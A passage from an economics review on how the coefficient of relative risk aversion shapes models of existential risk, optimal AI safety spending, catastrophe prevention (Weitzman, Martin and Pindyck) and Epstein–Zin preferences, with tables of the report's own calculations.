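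γ matters mainly through the last term. If future years are like this one, that term is v(c), the value of a year of life, times the number of years left. When γ is above 1, it therefore grows roughly in proportion to c^(γ−1) as people get richer, as in Hall and Jones's account of health spending.

### Turning research towards safety

In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) asks how economic growth should change when new technologies can save lives or end them. In his simplest example, almost every new idea raises consumption, but a tiny fraction kill huge numbers of people, so research is a game of Russian roulette. In a 2011 draft, Jones reports that safety eventually takes priority over growth under many standard utility functions, including log utility, and that the best growth rate sometimes falls to zero. This happens for the same reason that the planner in his later running-time model of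 AI stops running the AI: a year of life becomes too valuable to risk for more consumption.

Researchers can also work on life-saving technologies, such as vaccines. The formula for s shows how high γ must be for the planner to keep moving people into that work. Suppose consumption and safety both grow at a rate g. The death rate then falls at a rate of ηg, while the value of life rises at about (γ − 1)g. The share of income worth spending on safety depends on the product of the two, so it keeps rising only if

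γ > 1 + η

When η is 0.5, γ has to be above 1.5 for the planner to move almost everyone into safety in the long run. Consumption then grows at (1 + η)g/γ, which is three-quarters of the feasible rate when γ is 2 and half when γ is 3. These results come from a simplified version of the model, worked out here. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report, calls the shift into safety a "pivot to safety".

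### Risk that rises and then falls

In Jones's model, consumption doesn't cause the deaths that life-saving goods prevent. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft that became a working paper in 2020, made consumption itself dangerous. His hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output and δ̄ is a constant. A 1 percent rise in consumption raises the hazard by ε percent, and a 1 percent rise in safety lowers it by β percent. If ε is larger than β, an economy that always spends the same share on safety becomes more dangerous as it grows, and catastrophe is certain in the end.

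Aschenbrenner thinks this is probably the world we live in. Technological risk seems to have grown over the past century even though people have put more effort into safety, although he found no good data on that effort. A planner can still overcome the danger by moving workers and scientists into safety work, but only if γ is above 1. If γ is 1 or less, the planner moves them too slowly, and the hazard settles at a constant level above zero.

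In some cases, catastrophe is certain no matter how high γ is. Population growth increases the hazard by enlarging the economy, but it also supplies more researchers, who improve safety. Suppose each percentage point of population growth eventually produces R percentage points of growth in output per person. Catastrophe is then certain if (ε − β)/β is greater than R. Estimates of R range from 0.5 to 2. If R is 0.5, an ε of 0.75 and a β just below 0.5 would meet this condition, a case Aschenbrenner calls "surprisingly possible".

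Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later paper with the same title, use a simpler model. Technology A is the most that people could consume, and it grows at a rate g. The planner lets them consume a fraction x of it and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending it or by banning dangerous methods of production. Consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard rate is

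δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

In their example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people still consume the same fraction x of what they could, the hazard doubles. If they instead keep their old level of consumption, x halves and so does the hazard.

Raising consumption by 1 percent adds C·u′(C), or C^(1−γ), to utility for each unit of proportional increase. It also raises the hazard by β percent, which costs βδV on the same scale. Early on, people are poor and the future is worth little, so the gain is larger than the cost even when they consume everything. The planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises at a rate of αg. Once the cost has caught up, the planner chooses x to keep the two equal, which gives

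δ = C^(1−γ)/(βV)

What happens next depends on γ:

- If γ is above 1, V approaches an upper limit while C^(1−γ) keeps shrinking, so the hazard falls exponentially. The hazards add up to a finite total, and humanity has a chance of surviving forever.
- If γ is 1, C^(1−γ) is always 1, and the hazard falls only because V grows. In the long run it falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow. The hazards add up without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually.
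- If γ is below 1, C^(1−γ) and V grow at the same rate in the long run, so the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. Catastrophe is again certain.

If people start out poor enough and γ is at least 1, risk rises and then falls towards zero, but they can survive forever only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and fall an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar pattern in pollution. It would explain why we might be living in a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on preventing it.

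Their simulation sets γ at 1.5 and both the discount rate and the growth rate of technology at 2 percent. It begins in 1949. The hazard reaches about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving forever from today is about 65 percent. Their utility function has the same form as Growiec and Prettner's, but they set its zero point so that a year of life today is worth four years of consumption, which avoids the enormous values of life in the previous section.

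The table shows the long-run results for other values of γ, calculated here from their formulas, with α, β and g as in the simulation.

| γ | Growth of consumption | Years for the hazard to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95% a year | 730 |
| 1.5 | 0.8% a year | 173 |
| 2 | 0.67% a year | 104 |
| 3 | 0.5% a year | 69 |

People give up a rising share of what they could consume, but their consumption still grows. With γ = 1.5, the share they consume eventually falls by about 70 percent each century (calculated here).

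The threshold at γ = 1 is awkward because Chetty's central estimate of γ is exactly 1. At γ = 1, catastrophe is eventually certain in this model, while a slightly higher γ allows some chance of surviving forever. But the difference appears only over very long periods. With γ = 1 and the simulation's other values, the chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 10,000 is about one in ten (calculated here). Over the next century or two, values of γ just above and just below 1 would lead to nearly the same policy.

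The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the 2020 version of Aschenbrenner's model. According to *Summary*, a forum post about his paper *High risk, low reward*, he considered the model the best argument that we are in a time of perils. He objected that it treats consumption as the source of danger, when the growth of technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks. If technology is the source, a rich society's willingness to consume less is not a strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

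Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism. Technology now raises the hazard directly, which answers the objection as stated. But the new model also assumes that β is larger than α, so people can always reduce the danger from new technology by holding their consumption constant. If β were smaller, only consumption falling towards zero would prevent catastrophe. They leave this case out because growth would then make no difference to survival, but they offer no evidence against it.

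### Why faster growth can lower total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that when the danger comes from technologies that already exist, speeding up technological progress is usually safer than slowing it down. The total risk is the sum of the hazards over time, so it depends on how long people spend at each level of technology. If they move through the dangerous levels faster, they face each hazard for less time.

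Stopping growth is the worst choice in this model. If growth ended today and the hazard stayed at 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving the next thousand years would be 37 percent, and the chance of surviving forever would be zero (calculated here). Slow growth might not be enough either. With the simulation's other values, permanent survival would be possible only if technology grew faster than the fifth power of time for γ = 1.5, or faster than the square of time for γ = 3 (both calculated here).

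In one example, technology suddenly jumps ten years ahead. The hazard is higher straight after the jump, but people skip the ten years of risk they would otherwise have faced, and the chance of surviving forever rises by about 0.7 percentage points. If people expect faster growth, the future is worth more to them, so the planner spends more on safety even before anyone gets richer.

With γ below 1, catastrophe is certain and growth can affect only its timing, with faster growth possibly making it happen sooner. If γ is 0.7 and the other values are those of the simulation, the hazard settles at 0.3 percent a year, which gives an average time to catastrophe of about 330 years. A society that stopped growing at today's hazard of 0.1 percent a year would last 1,000 years on average (both calculated here).

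A commenter on the forum post *existential risk and economic growth 1* objected to the earlier model. If growth stopped for a thousand years, the commenter would expect the hazard to fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. The commenter is right if the danger comes from inventing and first using a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call *transition risk*. They use *state risk* to mean danger that lasts as long as the technology exists.

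For transition risk, the effect of faster growth depends on ζ, the percentage by which the hazard rises when technology advances 1 percent faster. If nobody spends more on safety in response, faster growth lowers total risk when ζ is below 1 and raises it when ζ is above 1. In Jones's AI model ζ is exactly 1, so total risk depends on how far the planner takes the technology, and the speed makes no difference. If the planner is already spending on safety and keeps adjusting the amount, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

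ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β = 2, the limit is 5 when γ is 1.5, 3 when γ is 2 and 2 when γ is 3 (this report's calculation). A higher γ therefore weakens the case for speed here. When γ is high, a small cut in consumption hurts a lot, so the planner adds only a little safety in response to faster progress.

The 2025 revision of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage from this version, which adds that growing too fast can also be dangerous. If doing more experiments at once raises the hazard more than proportionally, the safest growth rate is finite but still above zero as long as there is any state risk.

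All of this assumes that a planner sees the danger and acts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can go wrong when safety policy improves on a fixed schedule, however rich people are. The hazard at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A equals the square root of 1 + t, the chance of surviving forever is 14 percent (calculated here). If A grows a little faster than 1 + t, catastrophe is certain. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that real policy on existential risk is far from the best available.

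*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms that race to build artificial general intelligence once the market for it is large enough, even though they expect to lose from building it. If economic growth enlarges that market, it could push firms into racing even as it makes a planner more cautious.

### Spending on AI safety today

The growth models describe how spending should change over centuries. In his 2025 paper, Jones asks how much to spend now on reducing the risk from AI. He assumes that someone will build the AI, so the planner can't refuse the risk.

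In his baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He sets γ to 2, values the rest of a person's life at $10 million, and gives future generations no weight. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

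Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up economic activity worth about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality of about 0.3 percent. He admits that the comparison is loose, since the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount.

Jones never varies γ, but his first-order condition makes it easy to do so. The table shows the best share of GDP to spend on safety each year for his baseline and two variations. The 15.8 percent figure is his, and the others were calculated for this report.

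| Share of GDP worth spending | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 18.0% | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| Survivors become ten times richer | 23.0% | 17.8% | 15.2% |
| Everyone is already twice as rich | 19.7% | 24.3% | 27.8% |

In Jones's baseline, γ has little effect on optimal safety spending. The spending raises the chance of survival, and Jones bases the value of survival on what people pay to avoid small risks of death, whatever γ is. γ affects only how much utility people lose by giving up a large share of their consumption, so a higher γ slightly lowers optimal spending.

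The choice of whether to use AI at all is much more sensitive to γ than the choice of how much to spend on safety. A planner who uses AI accepts risk in exchange for extra consumption, and γ determines how much that consumption is worth. In Jones's adoption model, the largest risk worth taking for 10 percent growth falls from 35 percent to 1.9 percent as γ rises from 1.01 to 3. In the spending model, the best share of GDP stays between 15 and 23 percent even with a tenfold rise in consumption, because most of what people stand to lose is the life they already have.

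The last row assumes that spending a year's GDP still removes half of the removable risk after incomes have doubled. In this case, a higher γ raises spending, as it does in the growth models, because it makes the value of life rise faster with income. Two planners with different values of γ could therefore roughly agree on how much to spend today but disagree sharply about how much richer future generations should spend.

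γ also has no effect on whether to spend anything at all. Let W be the value of the lives that the removable risk puts at stake, measured in years of GDP. If ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the length of the period in years, Jones's approximate rule is to spend nothing if

ξ · T · W < 1

In the baseline, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6, so the left-hand side is 3 and spending is worthwhile. If spending were five times less effective, the left-hand side would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. γ drops out because the first dollar comes from people who are still consuming everything they earn, and the value of their lives is already measured at that level of consumption.

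Since nobody knows most of these numbers, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million.

| Jones's simulations | Average share of GDP | Runs with no spending |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 0–2% | 8.1% | 33.1% |
| Risk of 0–2%, one future generation counted | 18.4% | 15.0% |
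| Risk of 0–10% | 20.7% | 12.8% |

For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, which is a little over one cent per person (calculated here). They think the estimate leaves out a lot, such as the consumption people forgo because of regulation. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world spends too little on AI safety.

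The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that spending reduces the risk. The 8.1 percent average depends on the ranges Jones chose for how much of the risk spending can remove and how quickly, and he has no data for either. In slides from July 2025, he lists the evidence on effectiveness among his open questions, along with how to make AI companies take into account the risk they impose on everyone else. He raises, as one option, a tax on GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to fund safety research.

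## Catastrophes that leave survivors with less

Most of the models so far are about how much risk of death is worth taking to become richer. A war, an epidemic or climate change could instead leave people alive but much poorer. They would then be at the bottom of the utility curve, where γ has a much larger effect.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that everyone permanently loses 90 percent of their consumption, and that people can remove the risk by giving up a share w of their consumption for good. The largest share worth giving up satisfies

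u(1 − w) = 0.99·u(1) + 0.01·u(0.1)

The utility constant ū cancels out because everyone survives. With γ = 2, the rest of utility is −1 today and −10 after the loss, so its expected value is −1.09. A guaranteed consumption of 1/1.09, or 0.917, gives the same utility, so people would give up 8.3 percent of their consumption to avoid the risk. The table shows the same calculation for other losses. For comparison, it also includes a 1 percent chance of death when a year of life is worth six years of consumption.

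| Share worth giving up to avoid a 1% chance of (calculated here) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing half of consumption | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Losing 90% | 2.3% | 8.3% | 29% | 55% |
| Losing 99% | 4.5% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Dying | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

A higher γ makes the loss larger here, whereas in the extinction models it makes the gain smaller. When γ is above 1, each tenfold fall in consumption multiplies the utility lost by roughly 10^(γ−1), which is 10 for γ = 2 and 1,000 for γ = 4. The loss from death, in the bottom row, barely changes because the measured value of life fixes it.

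With γ = 4, people would pay ten times as much to avoid a 1 percent chance of poverty as to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. The formula produces this strange result because it rates very poor lives below death.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

If the loss grows so quickly as consumption falls, the planner's decision might depend entirely on the worst outcomes, however unlikely they are. Weitzman (2009) proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that it does under some common assumptions, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

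His model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries later. Consumption is 1 now and C later, after any damage from climate change. Weitzman asks how much consumption people would give up now for one more guaranteed unit later. The answer is the expected marginal utility of that unit, multiplied by a discount factor β:

price = β · E[C^(−γ)]

If y is the logarithm of C, marginal utility is e^(−γy), which grows exponentially as y falls. Suppose y has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean μ and standard deviation s. Very bad outcomes are then so unlikely that the price is finite:

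price = β · e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2)

In practice, people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, n, and their prior knowledge, whose strength Weitzman measures with a number k. They can never rule out a large s. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the bell curve into a *Student-t* distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has *fat tails*, meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Far from the middle, the probability density falls only in proportion to |y|^−(n+k).

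Marginal utility rises exponentially while probability falls only as a power, so marginal utility eventually rises faster than probability falls, and the price is infinite. This holds for any γ above zero and any finite number of observations n, and raising the discount rate doesn't change it.

Suppose γ is 2 and n + k is 10. Far out in the tail, an outcome that leaves a hundredth of today's consumption is about 1,000 times less likely than one that leaves a tenth, and marginal utility is 100 times higher. The next tenfold fall again raises marginal utility 100 times but makes the outcome only 58 times less likely. From there on, each worse outcome adds more to the price than the one before. If n + k is 100, this begins only when consumption is around 10^−22 of today's level (all figures calculated here). The infinite price therefore comes from levels of consumption on which no one could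 live.

Weitzman knew that the infinity couldn't be taken literally. He therefore assumed that consumption can't fall below a level D at which people die, and set D using the value of life. If survival is worth λ units of consumption,

D = (1 + (γ−1)λ)^(−1/(γ−1))

This matches the formula for the consumption level at which Jones's utility function reaches zero, with λ in place of v. Weitzman takes λ to be about 100 for an ordinary human life. He thinks it could be far higher for civilisation as a whole, though he admits nobody knows how much higher. In terms of λ, the theorem is that the price rises without limit as λ rises.

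| With γ = 2 (calculated here, except the 83%) | λ = 6 | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible consumption (today = 1) | 1/7 | 1/101 | 1/1,001 |
| Marginal utility there (today = 1) | 49 | about 10,000 | about 1 million |
| Share worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% chance of the end of all life | 2.9% | 33% | 83% |

Weitzman concludes that the choice of λ may matter more for climate policy than the discount rate, which economists had argued about much more.

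His figure of 100 is the value of a whole life divided by one year's consumption, while Jones's 6 is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones's figure is more consistent with a floor on yearly consumption. Using it instead of 100 for λ makes the floor about fourteen times higher and gives the worst outcome about 200 times less weight.

Weitzman's case for worrying about the climate also relied on rough estimates of the tail. He drew on 22 published studies, allowed for gases escaping from thawing soils, and assumed a 5 percent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers extremely crude and argued that their crudeness was the problem, because vague knowledge of the tail makes it fat.

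### Replies and an earlier warning

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate policy, accepted the mathematics but questioned how often it applies. In a draft, Nordhaus (2010) describes the theorem as holding only under "limited conditions" on both uncertainty and risk aversion. The proof does need both conditions, because either thin enough tails or a limit on marginal utility is enough by itself to make the price finite.

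Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of the criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He also addressed the reply that a cap removes the infinity, arguing in the same paper that the price, though finite, may still be huge and will depend on a cap that nobody knows how to choose. When Weitzman (2011) restated his argument for a symposium, he said he cared much more about its basic ideas than about the technical details.

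The symposium also included an article by Robert Pindyck. His later model with Ian Martin, described below, keeps CRRA but explicitly assumes that the tails aren't too fat. In 2013, Antony Millner examined welfare measures that include death as well as lost consumption.

A cap also changes which catastrophes deserve the most attention. Suppose γ is 2 and consumption can't fall below a seventh of today's level. A 5 percent chance of losing 80 percent of consumption, with no chance of anything worse, raises expected marginal utility to 2.2 times today's. A 1 percent chance of falling to the floor raises it to only about 1.5 times (both calculated here). With the cap, the more likely and less extreme catastrophe therefore gives people a stronger reason to save.

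The underlying problem was known before the climate debate. Geweke warns in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that the existence of expected CRRA utility is "fragile", because small changes in people's beliefs about the future can leave it without a finite value. Weitzman credits Geweke with the first example of this kind.

*On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* (Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues, 2012) explains that if log consumption has a Student-t distribution instead of a normal one, expected utility doesn't exist for any γ except 1. The expected losses are infinite when γ is above 1, and the expected gains are infinite when it is below 1. When γ is 1, utility is the log of consumption, so expected utility is the average of log consumption, which is usually finite. Economists often can't tell from their data which distribution is right. Geweke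 also showed that the problem can arise even when log consumption is normally distributed, if people have to learn its spread from experience.

Ñíguez and colleagues suggest changing the distribution instead of the utility function. They multiply the bell curve by a polynomial, which makes extreme outcomes more likely but keeps the far tail thin enough for expected utility to exist. When fitted to 50 years of monthly American consumption, this distribution matched the data better than the bell curve did, but it still implied fewer extreme months than occurred. The change is sensible for a model of business cycles but less convincing for catastrophes, because it assumes thin tails exactly where there are no data.

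### Several catastrophes at once

Weitzman lists other disasters his theorem might apply to, including pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. If preventing each one justified giving up most consumption, people couldn't afford to prevent them all. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) work out what to do when several catastrophes are each expensive to prevent.

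In a simple example, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, is 2, and two disasters are certain to happen at a future date unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption. If only one disaster threatened, people would give up 33 percent of their consumption, both now and at the future date, to prevent it. With both threatening, they would give up 40 percent to prevent either one, because the other disaster will leave them poorer and make each remaining unit of consumption more valuable. They would give up 60 percent to prevent both, which is less than the 80 percent obtained by adding the amounts for each.

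Suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35 percent of what people have. Preventing either one alone is worth 40 percent, so it is worth doing. Once people have paid to prevent one, however, preventing the other is worth only 33 percent of what they have left, so they should prevent only one.

Martin and Pindyck's general model has catastrophes that strike at random, possibly more than once, and permanently reduce consumption. If people would give up a share w to prevent a catastrophe and prevention costs a share τ, its benefit and cost in terms of utility are

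B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1  and  K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

The best set of catastrophes to prevent is the one with the largest value of

(1 + sum of B) / (product of all the (1 + K))

The benefits of preventing several catastrophes add up, while the costs multiply, because each payment leaves people poorer and the next one then reduces their welfare more. If people are already preventing catastrophe 1, catastrophe 2 is worth preventing only if its ratio of benefit to cost, B₂/K₂, is above 1 + B₁, where B₁ is the benefit of preventing catastrophe 1. Choosing projects one at a time, starting with the best, can also lead to the wrong set. In one example with three catastrophes, the first is the best one to prevent alone, but the best policy is to prevent the other two and leave the first.

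With log utility (γ = 1), people should prevent every catastrophe that is worth more to prevent than it costs. With a higher γ, they should be more selective. If there are many small catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent, they should prevent 17 when γ is 2, 9 when γ is 3 and 6 when γ is 4.

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven real threats, using numbers they describe as rough. An asterisk in the table marks the catastrophes worth preventing at each value of γ.

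| Martin and Pindyck's estimates | Yearly hazard | Average loss | Cost of prevention | Worth giving up, γ = 2 | Worth giving up, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 2% | 17% | 2% | 15.9%* | 30.9%* |
| Climate | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0%* |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 6% | 3% | 8.6%* | 14.1%* |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7%* | 7.9% |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1%* | 9.6%* |
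| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1%* | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Preventing any one of the seven catastrophes on its own is worth more than it costs at both values of γ, but people should prevent only five of them when γ is 2 and four when γ is 4. Raising γ from 2 to 4 adds a climate catastrophe to the set they should prevent and removes bioterrorism and storms. A climate catastrophe is rare but severe, and γ has the most effect on severe losses.

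This result depends heavily on outcomes that can't be estimated from Martin and Pindyck's data. In their distribution, one climate catastrophe in 10,000 leaves people with less than a tenth of their consumption. These catastrophes account for 0.4 percent of the average utility lost in a climate catastrophe when γ is 2, and 13 percent when γ is 4. Once γ passes about 4.3, the total expected loss from all seven threats becomes infinite (all calculated here). This is a milder form of Weitzman's problem, but it occurs at a value of γ that many finance researchers would consider normal.

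### Deaths as well as lost consumption

Some of these threats would kill people as well as reduce consumption. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into lost consumption. They assume that the value of a statistical life is six times a person's lifetime consumption, the same ratio as Jones's. With that ratio, they find that a given chance of death is at least as bad as losing five times that percentage of consumption.

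Multiplying a chance of death by five to get an equivalent loss of consumption works well for small risks. With v at 6, a 5 percent chance of death is as bad as losing 26 percent of consumption when γ is 1, 23 percent when it is 2 and 19 percent when it is 4. The conversion would fail badly for large death tolls. It turns an 18 percent chance of death into a 90 percent loss of consumption, which is about 300 times worse than the original risk under the formula with γ = 4 (all calculated here).

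Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (published in *The Economic Journal* in 2021), model deaths separately from lost consumption. One kind of catastrophe reduces everyone's consumption, and the other, such as a pandemic, kills a random share of the population but leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. The influenza of 1918–19 was roughly of the second kind. It killed huge numbers of people but had little effect on survivors' consumption.

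Choosing a utility value for the dead is the hard part. Treating them as people who consume nothing would make every death infinitely bad when γ is above 1. Martin and Pindyck instead base the loss on the value of a statistical life. They argue that this is reasonable even for a severe pandemic, because each person's chance of dying would still be small.

"Welfare Costs of Catastrophes: Lost Consumption and Lost Lives" finds that people should be willing to give up more than 10 percent of consumption every year to prevent future pandemics. A good part of this comes from the risk of economic disasters, and the risk of pandemics also raises what people should pay to prevent economic disasters. Whether one risk raises or lowers what people should pay to prevent the other depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. Someone who expects to be poorer has less consumption to lose, but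 each unit matters more to them. These two effects cancel out when γ is 1. When γ is above 1, the second is larger, so each risk raises what people should pay to prevent the other.

### Limiting the loss near zero

The simplest way to avoid extreme losses is to assume that nothing is worse than death. Weitzman in effect does this with his floor, below which utility is zero. Applying this assumption to the example at the start of this section, with v at 6, removes most of the effect of γ.

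| Share worth giving up to avoid a 1% chance of losing 90% (calculated here) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CRRA | 2.3% | 8.3% | 29% | 55% |
| Nothing worse than death | 2.3% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 5.4% |

The enormous payments at γ = 3 and γ = 4 therefore come almost entirely from treating poverty as worse than death, so people who find that idea implausible have no reason to accept those figures.

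With γ = 2, the floor is a seventh of today's average American consumption, and the model treats anyone below it as if they were dead. A planner would then see no benefit in helping survivors below the floor unless the help lifted them above it, which is a serious defect in a model meant for planning disaster relief.

Another approach measures utility from consumption above a subsistence level. Martin and Pindyck see no obvious way to choose that level, and consumption in their model could fall below it, where utility is undefined. If γ is 1 or more, this approach also makes the original problem worse, because utility falls without limit as consumption approaches subsistence rather than zero.

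Adding a constant to consumption works better. The function A − 1/(c + a), used earlier to give poor people more sensible scores, also limits the loss from poverty. With the same values of A and a, people would give up 3.8 percent of consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 90 percent of it, and 6.5 percent to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing everything (both calculated here). Unlike the floor, this function still counts every improvement in a poor person's life as a benefit.

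Masako Ikefuji, Roger Laeven, Jan Magnus and Chris Muris proposed *Burr utility*, a function with a similar aim. According to the economics blog Economic Logic (2010), marginal utility under this function is never infinite, and the function behaves like CRRA near zero and like CARA at high consumption. CRRA and CARA are probably reversed in that description, since marginal utility under CRRA is infinite at zero for any positive γ. In 2014, Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch proposed another function, whose utility stays bounded at every level of consumption.

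None of these functions has constant relative risk aversion, and each requires the modeller to choose at least one more number. The blog's author is also unsure about giving up infinite marginal utility, which guarantees that people in a model never choose to consume nothing.

In this example, the level of the cap matters much more than its shape, so Weitzman's warning that everything depends on the cap is only partly right. With γ = 2, ordinary CRRA implies giving up 50 percent of consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 99 percent. The floor reduces this to 5.7 percent and the added constant to 6.1 percent (both calculated here). These figures are close, despite the caps' different shapes, because both caps assume that a year of life is worth six years of consumption (λ = 6). If λ is 100 instead, the floor is too low to have any effect, and the answer with the floor is again 50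 percent.

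## One coefficient for risk, time and death

Someone with γ = 2 values an even chance of living on $50,000 or $100,000 a year as much as a guaranteed $66,667. In the standard model, if the same person doesn't discount the future, they would also accept $66,667 in each of two years in place of $50,000 in one and $100,000 in the other. A planner with this utility function would be indifferent between two people having $66,667 each and one having $50,000 while the other has $100,000.

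Under CRRA with discounted expected utility, γ sets the planner's dislike of risk, reluctance to shift consumption between dates, and dislike of inequality, because the planner adds up the same curved function over possible outcomes, dates and people. These are different attitudes, so someone could easily dislike financial risk but be happy for their consumption to vary from year to year.

In the button problem, γ matters only for comparing the gamble with the status quo, because consumption is constant after the decision and everyone has the same amount. The same is true of Jones's running-time model, which he calls "essentially static" because all the growth and risk arrive at once. Jones's adoption model and Growiec and Prettner's model have growth over time, so γ also determines how much people value being much richer later.

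Dislike of inequality matters when the gains are unequal. Suppose everyone starts at today's average, and a technology doubles total consumption. With γ = 2 and v, the value of a year of life, at 6, the planner accepts up to a 7.7 percent risk of extinction if everyone shares the gain equally, but only 1.5 percent if a tenth of the population gets all of it. With log utility, the cutoff falls from 10 to 3.8 percent (all figures calculated here). Growiec and Prettner describe a welfare function with a separate parameter for dislike of inequality, which ranges from counting only total consumption to counting only the poorest person's.

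They also warn that nobody knows how people's willingness to shift consumption over time relates to their caution about existential risk.

### Separating risk from time

In *Epstein–Zin preferences*, as de Groot, Richter and Throckmorton explain, risk aversion and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution are separate parameters. If σ is 1 divided by the elasticity, the formula is

R = (E[V′^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

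V = [(1−β)·c^(1−σ) + β·R^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

V is the value of a person's life from this year on, V′ is its value from next year on, and β is the weight on the future. The first line uses γ to turn an uncertain future into a guaranteed one that is equally good. The second line uses σ to combine that guaranteed future with this year's consumption, c. When σ equals γ, the formula ranks gambles the same way as ordinary CRRA.

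Suppose someone consumes $100,000 this year and has an even chance of consuming $50,000 or $100,000 next year, which is their last. If γ is 2, next year is worth the same as a certain $66,667. If they care equally about both years, the two years together are worth the same as a steady $81,600 a year when σ is 1, $80,000 when it is 2 and $71,800 when it is 10 (calculated here).

The same method can separate risk from time in Jones's adoption model, where AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent. First, σ converts each growth path into an equally good constant level of consumption. With σ = 2 and his effective discount rate of 2 percent, 2 percent growth is as good as constant consumption at twice today's level, and 10 percent growth is as good as six times today's level. Then γ determines how much risk is worth taking to move from two to six times today's level. The utility constant ū enters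 at this step.

| Risk worth taking for 10% growth (calculated here) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 36% | 14% | 9% |
| γ = 2 | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The diagonal, where γ and σ are equal, is the ordinary model. Raising both from 1 (log utility) to 2 lowers the cutoff from 36 to 4.9 percent. Most of this drop comes from risk aversion, since raising γ alone lowers the cutoff to 5.2 percent, while raising σ alone lowers it to 14 percent. Estimates of the elasticity, such as Hall's and Guvenen's, therefore affect the cutoff a lot for a planner with γ near 1 but very little for one with γ = 2.

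In the bottom row, a higher σ slightly increases the acceptable risk. With σ = 1, people value future growth so much that even 2 percent growth is as good as consuming 2.7 times today's level forever. Someone with γ = 3 gains little from consuming more than that.

Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, describe the separation as only partial. When γ and σ differ, people also care about when they learn the outcome of a gamble, even if they can't act on the information.

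### The value of life with separate parameters

That side effect may be realistic when the gamble is about survival. Córdoba and Ripoll (2013), in *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity*, point out that many people at risk of Huntington's disease, which is incurable, prefer not to take the genetic test. If σ is larger than γ, people in their model prefer to find out later. Studies of financial markets usually need γ to be larger than σ, so Córdoba and Ripoll suggest that people are more averse to financial risks than to health risks.

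Their model treats death as zero consumption and has no utility constant. This requires γ to be below 1, but σ can still be above 1. They set σ at 1.25 and choose γ to match the value of a statistical life in the United States. A value of $4.5 million gives a γ of 0.57, $9 million gives 0.74, and even $36 million gives only 0.85.

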